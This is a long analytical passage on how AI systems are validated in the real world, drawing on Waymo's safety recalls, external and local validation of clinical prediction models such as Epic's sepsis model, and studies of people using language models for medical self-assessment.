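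The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenarios in it and on a test track. Suppose that in 100 scenarios, the car passes both tests in 90, fails both in four, and passes in the simulator but fails on the track in six. The two tests agree in 94% of cases, but the simulator missed six of the ten real failures. If it missed the same share elsewhere, a simulated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a real rate of 2.5 in 1,000. The comparison also supports the simulator only for similar scenarios, so good agreement on dry roads is little evidence that the simulator correctly predicts how the car behaves in deep water.

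### Waymo's recalls

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive. The filings contain Waymo's own account of each defect.

| Hazard | Vehicles | Was the condition new? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | No, but the software was | Software update |
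| Flooded roads (spring 2026) | 3,791 | No, but it was rare | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Newly allowed by expansion | Software update and better planning around closures |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | No, it was the hazard of the June recall | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
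| Police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | No, but the sequence of events was unusual | Software update |

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept driving. The flood in San Antonio swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

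Floods are rare on any one road but easy to foresee. The software could already recognise deep water but responded to it wrongly, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs might not have prevented the failure. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, so "flooded road" could look fully tested in a scenario catalogue even if engineers had tried it only on slow streets.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits were therefore probably too narrow, or relied on forecasts that missed some of the flooding.

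### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and its staff expected new hazards there. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Baron quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". A Waymo engineering director mentioned construction and police activity in particular.

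According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

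Waymo restricted freeway driving again and by June 29 had updated the software in every driverless car. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and allowed remote workers to help more if a car entered a construction zone.

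The November recall concerns the hazard that this remedy was meant to remove. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to CBS News, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo's tests of the June software had not predicted how it would perform at real closures.

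On November 6, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The June update only partly covered this situation. It had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can also slow traffic outside construction zones.

It is unclear whether the June update made such incidents less frequent. Waymo listed 13 events over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, but it does not publish its freeway mileage, which may have grown. The events are also not independent, because Waymo's cars share their software and one closure can confuse several of them, as happened near Burlingame. Formulas that treat the events as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty.

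### Stopped school buses

A software change led some Waymo cars to drive past stopped school buses, which are a routine part of traffic on school days. The cars already had features to stop them getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on because the software wrongly classed them as blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour but no collisions.

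Neither of the two features involved was a new task for the car. The fault appeared when a change to one feature altered the effect of the other, so testing the prediction software alone could have missed it. Ullrich and colleagues point out that engineers likewise have to revalidate a neural network after fine-tuning it.

Waymo validated a fix for a software mistake that had led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and installed it between November 5 and 17. On January 12, 2026, a remote worker's mistake led to the same hazard. A Waymo car in Austin had stopped correctly for a school bus and sent the worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account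 by the federal accident investigators.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on November 9, 2026. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

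### Police hand signals

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably describes the same collision. It gives the car's speed as 8 miles per hour and lists no reported injuries.

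Police routinely direct traffic. CarPro's *NHTSA to driverless cars get out of the way* describes a letter in which NHTSA told developers that emergency scenes are part of everyday driving, rather than rare cases to work out later. The Austin collision was unusual because the car had to keep obeying an instruction after it lost sight of the person who gave it. A catalogue of test scenarios could list hand signals and blocked views separately without ever combining them.

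Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The fleet kept driving through junctions in the six months between the collision and that date.

### Restricting the ODD

Ullrich and colleagues describe two ways to respond when observation shows that an assumption about a driving system is wrong. Developers can change the system so that it copes, or narrow its scope so that the assumption holds again. Waymo narrowed the scope after the flood and after both sets of freeway incidents. Restricting the ODD is fast, and it limits the safety claim to conditions with better evidence.

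A restriction works only if the operator can tell in advance where the excluded condition will occur. Operators can easily exclude freeways, which are on the map, but floods are harder to exclude because they depend on the weather. Excluding stopped school buses would mean keeping cars off many ordinary streets at the start and end of the school day.

The freeway restriction has reduced Waymo's service considerably. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas and withdrew them in all five. After the June recall, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* noted that avoiding freeways could make journeys longer.

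Shifting driving from freeways to surface streets might also increase the number of crashes. Waymo has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a rate based mostly or entirely on surface-street driving. If its freeway rate were half of that, shifting 10 million miles would add about three injury crashes. Waymo has not published a freeway rate, and crashes at freeway speeds tend to be more severe, so the shift could increase or reduce overall harm.

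The DMV will lift its ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. If the standard were 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it approaches, Waymo would need about 3,000 approaches without an entry, by the 3/n rule. The approaches would have to involve many different closures, because passing the same one 3,000 times would show little about how the car handles others. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without carrying passengers.

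### A low crash rate alongside a specific hazard

Waymo's low overall crash rate does not rule out a serious weakness at construction zones. Suppose that each entry into a closed lane had a 2% chance of causing a death or serious injury. The 24 entries in the two freeway recalls would then cause an average of about 0.5 serious crashes, too few to notice next to the 58 expected of human drivers over Waymo's recorded mileage. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about this hazard. The risk falls largely on road workers, who do not benefit from a safer taxi ride.

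The lack of collisions in the autumn incidents is only weak evidence of safety. Eleven entries into closures without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. The limit is higher if several cars that entered the same closure are counted as one trial.

However, a recall is poor evidence of a high rate of harm. It covers every vehicle that shares the software, so one car on one flooded road led to a recall of 3,791. Human drivers make some of the same mistakes, but theirs don't lead to recalls. Five of them passed the same school bus in Austin on January 12. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

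Two hazards returned after Waymo had released remedies for them, which is stronger evidence against the company than the number of recalls. This gives regulators a reason to distrust Waymo's tests for closed lanes and stopped school buses, but it does not make the crash counts wrong. A safety case for these cars therefore needs a separate claim about each hazard, with its own evidence, as well as a claim about the overall crash rate.

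## Clinical models at other hospitals and in later years

A company can train a clinical prediction model on records from a few hospitals and sell it to hundreds of others, which may then use it unchanged for years. Each buyer has to judge from other hospitals' results whether the model will work on its own patients, much as an assessor has to judge what Waymo's record in Phoenix shows about Atlanta. But conditions such as sepsis are far more common than serious crashes, so a large hospital can test a model on its own patients within months.

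### Internal, temporal and external validation

Validation in medicine means testing a model on patients whose records were not used to train it. In internal validation, these patients come from the same dataset as the training patients. Developers set some aside at random or use cross-validation. A good result shows that the model has learned more than the peculiarities of its training patients. But the test patients had the same doctors, equipment and record-keeping as the training patients, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work at other hospitals.

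Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same hospital, and external validation tests it on patients from other institutions. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) count temporal validation as a kind of external validation in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but Kopanitsa (2026) lists it separately in *Validation is not enough*.

A Dutch model that predicts whether a child's kidney transplant will last ten years performed worse on patients from other countries. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* reports an AUROC of 0.77 among Dutch patients whom the developers had set aside for testing, 0.63 among German patients and 0.60 among French patients.

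Researchers can run any of these tests on stored records or on live data. In silent mode, the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. This can reveal problems that do not show up in stored records, such as a laboratory value that reaches the model hours late.

### The case against calling a model "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated", because each validation study covers only one place and period. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time.

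Patients can differ even when hospitals use the same entry criteria for a study. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Other researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, and the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median to 0.68. About a third of the drop was therefore due to the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

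To show how measurements can vary, Van Calster and colleagues describe 40 clinicians who recorded whether patients with ovarian tumours were using hormonal therapy. About 20% of the variation in the answers came from differences between the clinicians. Some had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model fitted to less careful measurements can even perform worse at a hospital that measures the same inputs more carefully.

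The effect of time is clearest for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, which was 2.7 times the actual rate of 2.8%. Patients had become older, but surgery and aftercare had improved, so the same patient characteristics now implied a lower risk, an example of concept shift. A hospital where 5% of patients died in 2011 would have seemed to do better than EuroSCORE predicted, although its death rate was nearly twice the average.

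EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no steady decline. Similarly, models predicting kidney injury at American veterans' hospitals kept an AUROC near 0.75 between 2003 and 2012 while increasingly overestimating the risk. Anyone who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem in both cases.

Taken literally, the argument would mean that almost no scientific result could be called validated, because past tests can't guarantee the result of the next one. Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistently good results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring. The practical questions are how much a model's performance usually varies and whether the original test measured what the buyer thinks it did.

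### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

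The network could score better on the first test by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUROC of 0.861. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without, the rule ranks about 73.7% of the pairs correctly, because the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Another 24.7% are ties, which count as half, because both X-rays came from the same hospital. The AUROC is therefore 0.737 + 0.247/2, or about 0.861.

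Neural networks can easily tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

To show that this affected pneumonia detection, the researchers trained new networks on samples in which 5% of X-rays showed pneumonia, but varied how many of those cases came from each of the two hospitals.

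| Pneumonia in the training sample | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did in the internal test, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. The differences in the internal results are much more certain than the Indiana results, which are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

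The original network's AUROC was higher in Indiana (0.815) than on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or NIH alone (0.733), so it had not become worse at reading X-rays. The 0.931 figure was misleading because it came from pooling X-rays from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. Reporting each hospital's results separately would have revealed this without any outside data.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hip fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78 in an ordinary internal test. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner, the urgency of the request and other details of hospital routine, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance.

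### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies patient record software to about 41% of the American inpatient market. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

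In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report that, at the alert threshold the Michigan researchers used, the model found a third of the sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

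Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise, though he said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic's figure was therefore a poor guide to how well the model predicted clinical sepsis, even at the hospitals where Epic had measured it. This is a problem of construct validity as well as external validity.

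The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect that suspicion. Such scores can raise the AUROC without helping the patient. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that examined this problem.

Performance also varied between hospitals, with an AUROC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The AUROC was lower at hospitals where sepsis, other illnesses and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Prevalence alone cannot explain this, so the patients must also have differed in ways that made sepsis harder to recognise.

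### Version 2 of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria instead of by billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had tuned it to local data. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model would find 60% of sepsis cases.

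| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 for the same patients, and version 2 was better at every site. But the same score still means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found well under 60% of its sepsis cases. False alarms also remained common. Hospitals would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

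The results don't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning. Version 2 also had a new algorithm and a better definition of sepsis, and all four systems had tuned the model, so nobody could measure how an untuned copy would perform. The comparison may also slightly favour version 2, because its alerts were live while version 1 ran without showing alerts to clinicians. If an alert led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, that patient became more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change.

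A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the model's scores, avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a locally trained copy of version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, similar to the results at the other sites. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, it was 0.85 and 0.94.

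The overall AUROC of 0.89 makes the task look easier than it is on the wards. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Such patients are fairly easy to rank below people who are seriously ill. Two hospitals with equally good models could therefore report different AUROCs if one counted more patients with minor problems.

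When Patel and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, Epic replied that most of the studies in the review had tested first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The reply is fair regarding the current product, but many hospitals had not switched to it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

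### What AUROC to expect at a new hospital

Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, studied how much a model's AUROC varies between settings. They collected 1,603 external validations of 469 models that predict the course of cardiovascular disease. Half of the models had at most two validations, too few to estimate each model's variation separately, so the researchers estimated how the variation is distributed across all the models. The standard deviation between settings, τ, was 0.055 on average.

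This number gives a rough forecast for a new hospital. Suppose a model has k earlier validations, each large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible. The hospital's AUROC differs from the model's true average with variance τ², and the average of the earlier results differs from the true average with variance τ²/k. A 95% interval for the new hospital is therefore

(average of earlier results) ± 1.96 × τ × √(1 + 1/k).

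The margin of error for a model's AUROC at the next hospital is ±0.15 with one earlier result and ±0.13 with two. It never falls below ±0.11, however many validations there are, because more results from other hospitals do not reduce how much the next one may differ from them. A model with a single published AUROC of 0.80 could score anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95 at the next hospital, a range that runs from poor to excellent performance.

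If sepsis models varied as much as cardiovascular ones, Epic's results from three sites would have implied an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.92 at a fourth. Michigan's 0.63 was below that range, which suggests a problem beyond ordinary variation. But sepsis models may vary more. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of 34 reports, found an average AUROC of 0.913 and estimated that the AUROC in a new setting would fall between 0.660 and 0.983. That range combines different models and definitions of sepsis, so it overstates how much any one model varies.

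Calibration can vary even more. Researchers tested the Wang model, which predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report that a new hospital could expect an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.87, but between 23% and 189% of the deaths the model predicts.

### Models that kept their performance

Some models do rank patients about as well at new hospitals. Epic's Deterioration Index estimates the risk that an inpatient will die or need intensive care. In the review by Patel and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.79 across 15 groups of patients, almost the same as Epic's own average of 0.80. Results for individual groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, and the lowest came from a group of only 500 patients with COVID-19. Epic's average was therefore accurate, but some hospitals would have been misled by it.

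A newer example is a model of cancer patients in *Saga* (2026). Its AUROC for predicting whether a cancer would progress within a year was 0.871 among patients from a later period and 0.856 at other medical centres. When its developers left out one centre at a time and tested the model there, the average AUROC was 0.849, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres. This standard deviation is less than half the typical variation in van Leeuwen's cardiovascular models.

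At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUROC every week for five and a half months and found no decline. The AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two small rural hospitals. The hospitals share one record system and helped to train the model, so the result shows that one locally trained model can work at different kinds of hospital within a health system, but not how well it would work elsewhere. Five and a half months is also short compared with the decade over which EuroSCORE's predictions became inaccurate.

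### Four unchanged systems after deployment

Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they entered routine use. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C helps outpatient specialists with diagnosis, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose model, threshold or intended use had changed, so any change in performance had to come from the conditions around the system.

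The table compares the validation study before release with the first six months of use and the period after that. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D, scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

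In Systems A and B, calibration got worse within months, while the AUROC barely changed. If System A's later calibration slope of 0.71 and intercept of −0.36 describe a single fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 2% had an actual risk of about 4%. A ward that calls a doctor when the predicted risk exceeds a fixed percentage would therefore call for the wrong number of patients.

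However, the fall in AUROC was not trivial. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so System A lost an eighth of its advantage over guessing when it fell from 0.82 to 0.78. System D lost about a fifth, even though its calibration changed the least of any system. Hospitals therefore have to monitor both AUROC and calibration.

Kopanitsa also examined what changed alongside calibration by fitting a regression for each system that related its calibration slope to several indicators. The variables were in standard units, so a coefficient of −0.4 means that the slope tended to be 0.4 standard deviations lower when the indicator was one standard deviation higher.

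| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changes in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Changes in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Changes in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late data tracked the decline much better than patients' age and sex did. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. In models that pooled the systems, indicators of missing and late data explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for patient characteristics. These indicators also tended to change before calibration did. A hospital can see missing data immediately, whereas confirming a case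 of sepsis took up to two weeks and confirming one of System C's diagnoses took up to eight.

These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Each system contributes only about two years of monthly figures, and two quantities that drift over time can look related by chance. The pooled model allows for a steady trend, but not for every shared pattern. Demographics may have mattered little only because they hardly changed, and Kopanitsa warns against concluding that changes in the patient population are irrelevant.

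All four systems belonged to one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not name them, so other researchers cannot check whether the same products declined elsewhere. Some of the initial drop may also reflect an over-optimistic validation study instead of a change in conditions, but that cannot explain the whole decline, because performance continued to fall after the first six months. The study also excludes systems that anyone had updated, so it shows only what happens to clinical models without maintenance.

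### Recurring local validation

If results from other hospitals are a weak guide and local results go out of date, a hospital could test the model itself and keep repeating the test. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes making this the standard. The hospital would first test the model on its own past patients and then run it in silent mode on current ones. It would then tune the model on data from the silent period, put it into use, and repeat the evaluation at intervals. Software companies already manage machine learning models this way.

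Youssef and colleagues argue that external validation tests clinical models for the wrong kind of success, because many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order and when. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Local tests can also measure what external ones usually can't, such as whether staff act on the scores and whether the benefit justifies the cost. Their two-page argument includes no data of its own. Wong and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and van Leeuwen and colleagues also recommend local testing, but in addition to external validation.

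Small hospitals would struggle to carry out the proposal because they see too few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. The two small rural hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about 11 months to reach 100 cases and nearly two years to reach 200. A model's calibration may deteriorate before then, as that of Kopanitsa's System A did within six months.

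A small test can still detect a large failure. With 50 cases, a hospital can estimate the ratio of actual to predicted cases to within about 28%. That is not precise enough to detect a slight error, but it would show that a model predicts nearly three times too many deaths, as EuroSCORE eventually did. Youssef and colleagues add that even small amounts of local data are valuable for tuning a model. However, tuning produces a new model that the hospital needs to test on further patients, and the smallest hospitals are the least likely to have them.

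Testing at a single hospital can also miss a shortcut that outside data would expose. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a neural network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). A pneumonia detector that relied on the type of scanner could pass every local test until the hospital replaced its scanners. The next local test would reveal the problem, but only after the detector had misjudged patients. Zech and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data from a varied group of hospitals, even for a model intended for only one.

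Training and testing models locally also take work. To train the sepsis model on its own data, Mass General Brigham had to match each input to its records and assemble about 250,000 past encounters. Many hospitals do not test such tools before using them. Suppliers can automate part of the work, as Epic has begun to do, but hospital staff still have to define the outcome, interpret the results and decide whether to switch the model off. Hospitals could also use fewer models. *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of the field, calls for fewer but better models and more money to validate them.

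Publishing the results of local tests would show which models tend to work and help hospitals choose between products, because one hospital's local test is an external validation for every other hospital. Shared results would also help small hospitals interpret their own. Suppose a model's AUROC averages 0.80 elsewhere, with the usual standard deviation of 0.055 between hospitals, and a small hospital measures 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each figure by its precision gives the local result 0.055² / (0.055² + 0.05²) = 55% of the weight, for an estimate of about 0.75. Insurers use the same reasoning when they combine a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities.

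The calculation treats the hospitals as using the same model. Once each has tuned its own copy, their results come from related but different models, and the cardiovascular registry does not show how much performance varies among such copies.

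## How patients, clinicians and the model's own effects change results

A hospital that keeps testing a prediction model on its own patients learns only how well the model predicts. Whether patients benefit also depends on what staff do with the predictions, so the people who use a model are part of its operating conditions, like the equipment and the mix of patients.

A good model doesn't always improve the decisions of the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

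### Members of the public using language models

In an experiment that Mukundan and colleagues cite, Bean and colleagues studied how people assess medical problems without a doctor's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

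The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition when tested alone and when in conversation with a participant. The last column shows how often it chose the right course of action when tested alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
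| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about equally well at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

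The exchange failed in two places. First, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations, partly because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. Second, many participants left a relevant condition out of their answer even after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

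The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two kinds of test without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also had a language model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

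The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how people would do now. A newer model might ask better questions and so lose less information, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher test scores would carry over to real users. The participants were also paid volunteers imagining an illness, without the fear or physical sensations of having one. A repeat of the experiment would need a new control group, since search engines now often answer medical questions with AI-generated summaries.

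### Simulated cases and real patients

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, without human users. A language model plays a panel of doctors who discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, results published in *Science* in October 2026 show that the system was 83.2% accurate on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

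*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an earlier version of the study. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the file doesn't contain the answer, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the question was off track. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found eight that might be inappropriate, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

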